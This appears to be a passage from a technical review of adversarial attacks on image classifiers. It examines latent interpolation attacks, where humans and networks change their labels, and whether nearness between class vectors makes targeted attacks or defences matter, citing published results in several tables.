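Their attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image into a code (the encoder E) and to rebuild the image from it (the decoder). With X_O for the original and X_T for the target, the mixed code is

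b · E(X_O) + (1 − b) · E(X_T).

The attacker decodes the mixture and measures the pixel distance between the result and the original image. A binary search then finds the smallest b, and so the mixture closest to the target, that keeps this distance within a fixed limit. The search doesn't use the classifier, so it goes as far as the limit allows rather than stopping at the smallest change that alters the classification. The attacker checks whether the classification has changed only after the search ends.

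Schneider and Apruzzese tested four versions on VGG-11, a small convolutional network, using handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. One version mixed pixels. Another mixed the classifier's own representations, taken from its last convolutional layer, and used a trained decoder to turn the mixtures back into images. The other two used the separate autoencoder, but first passed one of the two images through the classifier's representation and back, which removes details that the classifier ignores.

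| What they mixed | Digits that kept the original label | Clothes that kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8% | 42% |
| Autoencoder codes, original simplified | 21% | 53% |
| Autoencoder codes, target simplified | 28% | 57% |
| The classifier's representations | 44% | 64% |

Without an attack, accuracy was above 99% for digits and above 90% for clothes. The same altered images worked about equally well on two other networks.

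Mixing the classifier's representations was the least effective method, although it is closest to the geometry of class vectors. The representation keeps little information that isn't relevant to the label, so the decoded images were poor copies of the originals. These copying errors used up much of the permitted pixel distance before the image had moved far towards the target.

Pixel mixing had an advantage because the limit was set in pixels. For a given pixel distance from the original, the image nearest to the target is the one on the straight line between them. Pixel mixing also produced the most obvious fakes, with both the original and the target plainly visible.

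The difference between the two datasets is probably due to how far the limit allowed pixel mixtures to go toward the target. Judging by the average distances, they could go about 67% of the way for digits but only about 42% for clothes, so most of the digits had passed the halfway point and most of the clothes had not.

Schneider and Apruzzese remark that the outcome depends on the permitted change and on whether the original and target classes "are embedded near each other", which in turn depends on how alike they look. They found it hard to turn a shoe into a T-shirt or a 2 into a 5. It makes sense that nearness would matter when the permitted change is fixed, because a given distance covers a larger part of a shorter path. But they only gave examples, and did not measure how near the classes were or report success for each pair. The hard pairs also differ in shape, so the effect of nearness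 in the representation can't be separated from that of visual similarity.

Their success rates also include images that a person would relabel. Some altered images differed only slightly from the original, some were ambiguous, and some looked like the target class. If an altered 9 looks like a 1, classifying it as a 1 is correct.

### What current generators put in the middle

Whether a hybrid appears halfway depends on the generator. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (Yue, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Sphere Encoder, which spreads the codes of its training images evenly over a sphere so that any random point on the sphere decodes to a realistic image. As the code moves from a cheetah's towards a dog's, the decoded image switches suddenly from one animal to the other. Yue and colleagues argue that a reliable generator has to behave this way, since a random point would otherwise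 often decode to a hybrid. They contrast this with GANs, whose images tend to change slowly and show distorted objects along the way.

*Generative Anchored Fields* (2025) reports the opposite behaviour on the same collection of animal faces. Its generator learns a separate component for each class, and mixing two of these components in different proportions gave a smooth transition for all three pairs of classes. This study mixes parts of the generator while the other mixes the codes of images, but both describe the result as interpolation between classes.

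If the image switches suddenly from one class to the other, an attacker has almost no intermediate images to use. The image looks like a cheetah until shortly before it looks like a dog, so a classifier that changes its answer anywhere else is clearly wrong. A smooth transition gives the attacker many intermediate images, but a person may not be sure what they show.

Even for a single generator, there can be several reasonable lines between two points. Stable Diffusion generates images from text, which it receives as a list of vectors. The obvious way to interpolate between two prompts is to mix the vectors that share a position in the two lists. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) points out that the generator does not depend on the order of the vectors, so the paper treats each prompt as an unordered set. It chooses which vectors to mix using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets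 with the smallest total distance.

*Sphere Encoder 2* (Yue, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) extends interpolation to all of ImageNet. It keeps the random point fixed and moves the vector that specifies the class from one class to another, along an arc instead of a straight line. The published examples range from similar pairs of classes to very different ones. These vectors control what a generator draws, so the angles between them need not match the angles between a classifier's class vectors. The examples are only pictures and don't include measurements of where a classifier's answer changes.

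### Searching for the boundary with a generator

Software testers use latent interpolation to find images that a classifier can barely decide on. Mimicry, a tool described in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), mixes the latent codes of images from different classes in the image generator StyleGAN. It tries many sets of mixing weights, keeps the more promising ones and varies them until the images lie near the decision boundary. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses the same framework to study how restricting the generator to more typical codes affects the search.

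*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) mixes a controlled amount of another class's code into the original code. To keep the result realistic, it also trains a second network to detect mixed codes.

Interpolation can show that an answer changes without showing why. *Feature-Aware Test Generation* notes that mixing whole codes changes relevant and irrelevant features at once. Its tool, Detect, changes one feature at a time.

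*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) targets the boundary directly, steering a generator towards images that a classifier gives two labels with equal probability, such as a digit that could be a 3 or a 7. It uses these images to study how people differ in what they see.

### Where people and classifiers change their minds

An interpolation attack needs a stretch of the line where the network's classification has changed but people's has not. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured both changes on the same images. They mixed CLIP's text embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70% rabbit, and generated images from the mixtures with Stable Diffusion. They also varied how closely the generator followed the text, which gave 300 images.

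Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose between duck and rabbit. Eight ImageNet classifiers judged the same images. Hu and colleagues then estimated the proportion of rabbit at which each person and classifier was equally likely to choose either animal. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and an elephant in place of the duck.

| Line | Proportion of rabbit at which people change | Proportion at which classifiers change |
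|---|---|---|
| Duck to rabbit | 47–49% | 36–46% |
| Elephant to rabbit | 48–53% | 44–53% |

The ranges cover the six generator settings, and those in the last column also cover all eight classifiers. With pure prompts, the classifiers made only one mistake in 960 answers, so they were not simply bad at generated images.

Along the line from duck to rabbit, every classifier switched its answer before people did, by 2 to 13% of the line's length. An attacker starting from a duck could use the images in this gap, which the classifier calls "rabbit" and most people still call "duck". The gap would not help an attacker starting from a rabbit, because the classifiers still answer "rabbit" after people have switched to "duck". The images in the gap are also somewhat ambiguous to people. Judging by how steeply people's answers changed, about a fifth of those answers would already be "rabbit" where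 a typical classifier is undecided.

The experiment could not detect a third class, because Hu and colleagues ignored the probabilities for all ImageNet classes except ducks and rabbits. A classifier whose top prediction for a hybrid was "goose" would still count as predicting duck or rabbit.

They chose the elephant because it differs more from a rabbit in both looks and meaning. If nearness made the answer change earlier, the change should come earlier on the line between rabbit and duck, and it did for most of the classifiers. But they did not measure how close the classes were in any network, and two pairs of animals are too few to establish a pattern. They suggest that the size of the shift may depend on how easily a classifier separates the two classes, or on an asymmetry in how it represents them. If the two class vectors had equal length and there were no biases, the change would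 come exactly halfway on both lines.

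## Whether nearness between classes makes attacks easier

Several researchers have suspected that an attack works better when the original class and the target class lie close together. The reasoning needs three premises:

1. To turn a mushroom into a reef, an attack has to cross the boundary between the two classes.
2. That boundary is nearer when the two class vectors are nearer.
3. A short distance in the representation means a small change to the image.

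Nearness between classes helps predict which wrong answer an attacker can produce most easily. But attacks on ordinary networks also reach distant classes with changes too small to see. Nobody seems to have measured how much the angle between two class vectors matters by itself.

### Which boundary an attack has to cross

A targeted attack must, almost by definition, cross the boundary between the original class and the target class, because the network classifies a mushroom image as "reef" only if reef scores higher than every other class, including mushroom.

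An untargeted attack can succeed by crossing the boundary into any other class. With 1,000 classes there are 999 others, so the nearness of one particular class matters only if its boundary is among the nearest to the image.

*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes a much stronger claim, that an attack can turn a class only into a nearby one. It assumes that no attack can move a class further than a fixed "forbidden distance", and it counts two classes as neighbours if they are closer than this. If the claim were right, a class far from all others would be safe. But Sabour and colleagues had already made networks assign photographs to randomly chosen classes with barely visible changes, so the claim fails for ordinary networks unless the forbidden distance is large enough to make nearly every class a neighbour.

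### How the angle affects the distance to the boundary

If an image's representation coincides with its class vector, its distance to the boundary is sin(θ/2), which shrinks as the classes get closer. For real photographs, the angle has two opposing effects. The distance from h to the boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by ‖w_a − w_b‖. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the gap as the distance an attack has to cover and the divisor as its speed. Moving two class vectors together usually narrows the gap, but it also slows the attack, because the two scores then respond almost identically to any change in h. For the same gap, the nearer class is therefore harder to reach.

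A little algebra shows what remains. Let φ be the angle between h and w_a − w_b. Without biases, the gap is ‖w_a − w_b‖ ‖h‖ cos φ, so the distance to the boundary is

‖h‖ cos φ.

Because the length of w_a − w_b cancels out, the angle between the classes affects the distance to the boundary only through φ. Images of class a tend to lie in the direction of w_a. For those images, the nearer class b is to class a, the closer φ is to 90 degrees and the closer the boundary is to the image. This may not hold for images that lie in other directions.

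Suppose the class vectors are (1, 0, 0) for mushroom, (0.5, 0.87, 0) for reef and (0, 0, 1) for truck. A mushroom photograph with h = (1, −0.5, 0.6) then has a mushroom score of 1.

| Target | Angle to mushroom | Score | Gap | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reef | 60° | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Truck | 90° | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The reef's vector is nearer to the mushroom's, but the boundary with the truck is less than a third as far away.

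Melamed and colleagues use the same ratio to choose which classes to target in their method, MALT. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing networks, includes targeted attacks on the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT considers the top 100, divides each class's score gap by how fast that gap changes with the pixels, and attacks the nine classes with the smallest results. On networks trained to resist attacks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more, and it was about five times as fast on ImageNet. For two photographs, an attack on the highest-scoring wrong class failed, but attacks on the classes ranked 18th and 52nd worked.

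### How far a small change can move the representation

The step from the representation to the image is the weakest part of the argument, because some pixel changes move h much further than others of the same size.

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares networks' internal responses to images before and after an attack. The cosine similarity between the two responses falls from layer to layer. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it drops to nearly 0.2 for PGD and for BIM, a closely related attack. This means that a small change to the image has rotated the internal response by about 78 degrees.

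*The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that adversarial changes move the representation unusually far in the direction from the true class's vector toward the new class's vector, as the geometry of the class vectors suggests. But if a small change can move the representation a long way in that direction, an attacker has less need of a nearby target class.

### Where attacks end up when any wrong answer counts

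The best evidence that nearness matters comes from a study of the wrong answers that attacks produce. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started from 19,025 photographs that seven networks, five convolutional and two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They altered the photographs using PGD, with changes of up to 38 steps out of 255, and a method by Carlini and Wagner that keeps the total change small. They then analysed 289,244 altered images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them, counting any wrong answer as a success.

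In 71.1% of cases, the wrong answer was already among the network's top five classes for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the correct class, so a random wrong answer would be among the other four only 0.4% of the time. Many answers also stayed within the same WordNet group:

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong answers within the group | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
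| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 41% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | 1% |

The pattern was weaker for artefacts than for organisms.

The mistakes these attacks cause look much like the ones networks make without any attack. When Malashin and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, about eight in nine of its mistakes stayed in the right broad group. When any wrong answer counts as success, an altered image apparently tends to cross a nearby boundary, usually into a related class. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether labelling one brown dog as another should count as a successful attack. Their figures don't measure how hard the other classes are to reach, because an attack could succeed without reaching them.

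Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report a similar pattern for aerial photographs in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition*. They used t-SNE to map the representations from a ResNet-50 trained on 21 kinds of land use. Like UMAP, t-SNE is designed to keep nearby points together, but it can distort distances. In the examples they show, the wrong answers mostly came from the five classes nearest to the original on this map. With only 20 wrong classes, a random wrong answer would be among those five a quarter of the time. They also noticed that most of the wrong answers were "beach", which may be an easy target whatever the original class.

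Tests on current models find a much weaker link. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on 12 models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.5. For all 12, the average CLIP similarity between the original and target images was higher in successful attacks than in failed ones. The differences were small, and the paper cautions that they don't show that similarity causes success. If all the models were tested on the same image pairs, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a pair that makes the attack easy on one model probably does so on the others.

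*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It keeps the source, the target class and the attack settings fixed, and varies how closely the image's content is related to the target. It derives a lower bound on how often an attack transfers to another network, assuming that related content never weakens the evidence for the target. But the comparison changes what the picture shows, not the angle between the two classes.

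### What it costs to reach a distant class

If distance protected a class, attacks would have difficulty moving an image into a class far from its original one. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, tested this by sorting ImageNet's classes into 11 groups based on WordNet, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothes. They attacked ResNet-50 on 3,000 photographs and counted how often the new predicted class belonged to a different group.

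| Attack | Changed the answer | Moved it to another group |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, any wrong answer | 100% | 40.5% |
| DeepFool, any wrong answer | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| BIM, aimed at the least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |
| FilterFool | about 100% | about 100% |

Most untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, stay within the group, as they did in Ozbulak and colleagues' study. When BIM instead targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, it nearly always leaves the group. The untargeted attacks evidently stayed close because success did not require them to go further.

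FilterFool, the researchers' own attack, trains a small network to imitate a photo filter, such as one that sharpens details. The training also lowers the scores of all the classes in the original group and raises the highest score outside it. FilterFool's images are meant to look filtered, so the changes can be large, and the attack's success doesn't show that small changes would work.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how large the changes have to be. For a target class t, one version of their attack looks for the change δ that minimises

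‖δ‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0 ).

Once the target outscores every other class, the second term is zero and only the size of the change matters. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions of the attack minimise the largest change to any colour value or the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and every attack succeeded.

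| Size of the change | Any wrong answer | Average target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change, ‖δ‖ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to a colour value (steps out of 255) | about 1 | about 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Reaching the least likely class took about seven times as much total change as getting any wrong answer, and 2.3 times as much as reaching an average target, so distance in this sense does make an attack harder. But even a total change of 2.22, spread evenly over the image, is only about one step out of 255 per colour value, so the extra change needed doesn't protect an ordinary network. It would matter more to an attacker who can alter only a few pixels, and it could also matter for a network trained to resist attacks, because many attacks on such a network already fail at the usual limits.

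Attackers who don't know the network's weights can also reach distant targets. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that uses other networks to design a change to the image, then queries the attacked network to see whether it worked. In a test on 100 photographs, the attack always got DenseNet-121 to give its second most likely label, with an average of 1.02 queries. For the least likely label, it succeeded 97% of the time, with an average of 2.20 queries.

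When an attacker can't query the network under attack, the success rate can depend heavily on the details of the attack. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, used 1,000 photographs from a competition with preassigned target classes, to which networks initially give almost no probability. With the usual loss and 20 steps, 26.9% of the attacks designed on ResNet-50 also worked on DenseNet-121. With 300 steps and a loss that simply raises the target's score, 72.5% did. Only 9.4% of those stronger attacks worked on Inception v3, even though the photographs and targets were the same.

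### The image's own second choice

Most of these comparisons define near and far targets by the network's scores for a particular photograph, as the "second most likely" or "least likely" class, rather than by the angles between class vectors. The two measures are related, since classes with similar vectors get similar scores. But if a photograph shows a mushroom on the back of a truck, "truck" may well get the second-highest score even if the vectors for the two classes are far apart.

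The network's second choice for an image may therefore predict the result of an attack better than the distance between the classes does. Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool nearly always swapped the network's first and second choices. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that unaltered images were already closer, on average, to the class the attack would reach than to other wrong classes. This finding also concerns individual images, and it could hold even if all the class vectors were equally far apart.

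One could separate the two explanations by attacking many photographs of one class with the same target. The angle between the classes is then fixed, so any difference in the required change must come from the photographs. One could also compare targets at different angles but with equal gaps in scores. None of these studies seems to have made either comparison.

The target class itself also affects how often attacks succeed. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% when it was "road". The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by colours or other broad features that are hard to imitate with a small change.

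The original class also affects how often attacks succeed. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) reports that when the target was snakes, 84% of attacks on monkeys succeeded, compared with 32% of attacks on clothing. When the target was beetles, 51% of attacks on terriers succeeded, compared with 16% of attacks on fungi. In both cases, attacks toward an animal class succeeded more often when the original class was also an animal, as one would expect if nearness helps. However, these are only the extremes, and the paper reports no consistent pattern across targets.

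In other results, an attack's success depends on its direction. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), an attack turned a handwritten 9 into a 7 in 94.4% of cases, but a 7 into a 9 in only 20.8%. A measure of distance that is the same in both directions, such as the angle between two class vectors, can't explain this difference.

Researchers often assume that nearness makes attacks easier. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) treats it as prior knowledge that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) examined how many queries it took to turn each CIFAR-10 class into each other class by drawing scratches on the image. Deer were the easiest to attack, and cars and trucks the hardest. The paper conjectures that similarity between classes helps, but concludes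 that WordNet does not measure similarity well enough to explain the results.

### Defences that push classes apart

If nearness between classes makes a network vulnerable, moving the classes apart should make it harder to attack. *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this. It defines the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest fixed pattern that, when stamped on images of a, makes the network label nearly all of them as b, so this distance is not an angle.

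In an ordinary ImageNet network, turtles were closer to birds than dogs were to cats, as measured by the size of the pattern needed to turn one class into the other. Turning turtles into birds took a pattern of size 615, equivalent to completely changing about 14 × 14 pixels, while turning dogs into cats took one of size 1,058.

To increase these distances, Tao and colleagues take a trained network and choose a pair of classes. They find the smallest pattern in each direction, stamp the patterns on images of the two classes, and train the network to keep giving the correct labels. They then repeat this with other pairs, favouring those whose distance is growing fastest. The results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 were:

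| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | not given | 53 |
| Ordinary, then separation | 90.3% | unchanged | 110 |
| Adversarial | 74.9% | 42.8% | 210 |
| Adversarial, then separation | 74.0% | 43.0% | 271 |

Separating the classes doubled the distance between them in the ordinary network but did not make the network more resistant to PGD. In the adversarially trained network, separation increased the average distance by 29%, and accuracy under attack barely changed. Adversarial training by itself increased the distance far more than separation did, so greater distance between classes can be a by-product of resistance to attacks as well as something to train for.

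Tao and colleagues designed their method to defend against backdoors, which are fixed patterns that trigger a wrong answer chosen by an attacker. In 59 networks with planted backdoors, it reduced the backdoors' success rate from almost 100% to an average of 1%. They state that it does not defend against ordinary adversarial examples, because individual images can remain close to a boundary even when the classes as a whole are far apart. *DECK* (2022) describes another method for widening class distances, which raised the average distance from 26.2 to 44.6 and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The paper describes the effect on robustness only as "no robustness loss".

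Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, aim directly at adversarial examples. For each attacked image in a training batch, they find the nearest image from another class. They then try to remove whatever the two have in common before calculating the loss, and do the same for unaltered images. If z is the image's list of scores and z* is its neighbour's, removing a fraction λ of the shared part would give

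z − λ (z · z* / ‖z*‖²) z*.

The published formula is instead

z − λ (z · z* / ‖z‖²) z,

which subtracts a multiple of z from itself. This rescales all the image's scores by the same factor, and with the chosen λ of 0.001 the change is tiny. It can't alter which class wins or turn z away from its neighbour. If the code follows the formula, the method doesn't remove the shared part at all, and any benefit must have another source.

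Singh and colleagues add their method to MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, so the fairest comparison is with MART alone. TRADES and squeeze training are other forms of adversarial training. All the networks here are ResNet-18s, and the attacks change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, normal images | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, normal images | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
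|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.8% | 47.6% | 57.3% | 24.6% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 24.7% |
| Squeeze training | 83.1% | 50.5% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| MART | 80.7% | 47.5% | 55.0% | 25.1% |
| MART with projection removal | 81.3% | 49.1% | 55.4% | 26.3% |

Projection removal adds 1.2 to 1.7 points to MART's accuracy under AutoAttack. Nearly all the resistance to the attack comes from adversarial training, since an ordinary network gets almost every image wrong at this attack strength. On CIFAR-10, TRADES and squeeze training do better without using projection removal, and their lead is wider on a larger network.

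The evidence that separation causes even this small gain is weak. When Singh and colleagues varied λ, which sets the strength of the removal, from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.1% and 54.8%, compared with 54.0% for MART alone. They also measured how well attacked images from different classes separate. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when classes overlap, rose from −0.008 to 0.009. The Fisher ratio, another measure of separation, rose more clearly, from 0.13 to 0.46. But there is no version of the method without adversarial training, so the experiment can't show what separation does by itself.

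The AutoAttack figures are also upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. MALT has found adversarial images that AutoAttack missed on other networks trained to resist attacks.

The bottleneck experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, which did not use adversarial training, suggest the same conclusion. Reducing the overlap between class vectors by four fifths barely improved accuracy under attack.

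### An experiment that would isolate the angle

One could test whether the angle itself matters by fixing the class vectors of two unrelated classes, such as mushroom and garbage truck, at 60 degrees in some networks and 90 degrees in others. All the other class vectors would stay at right angles to both, and all would have the same length. A ResNet-50 has more than enough dimensions for this. Jiang et al. and Gao et al. have trained networks with fixed class vectors, but they compared accuracy on normal images, not resistance to attacks.

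The next step would be to train several networks at each angle and compare only those with about the same accuracy, since a more accurate network may also have larger gaps between its scores. The comparison would use the smallest change to each mushroom photograph that makes the network classify it as a truck, and the smallest change to each truck photograph that makes the network classify it as a mushroom, because attacks can be easier in one direction than the other. The smallest change towards a third class, whose angle to the mushroom class is the same in every network, would serve as a control.

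If all three premises held exactly, an attack at 90 degrees would need a change about 1.4 times as large as one at 60 degrees, which is the ratio of the two values of sin(θ/2). The control should not change. If the earlier layers compensate, for example by making h more sensitive to the pixels that separate the two classes, the ratio would be closer to 1. Recording both the gap and the speed at which it closes would show which of the two had changed.

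Nobody appears to have run this experiment. *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) comes closest. It fixes the class vectors at right angles and trains the rest of the network either on normal images alone or with adversarial ones as well, but it tests no other angle for comparison. The paper also reports that, with the class vectors fixed this way, including adversarial images in training still improves robustness.
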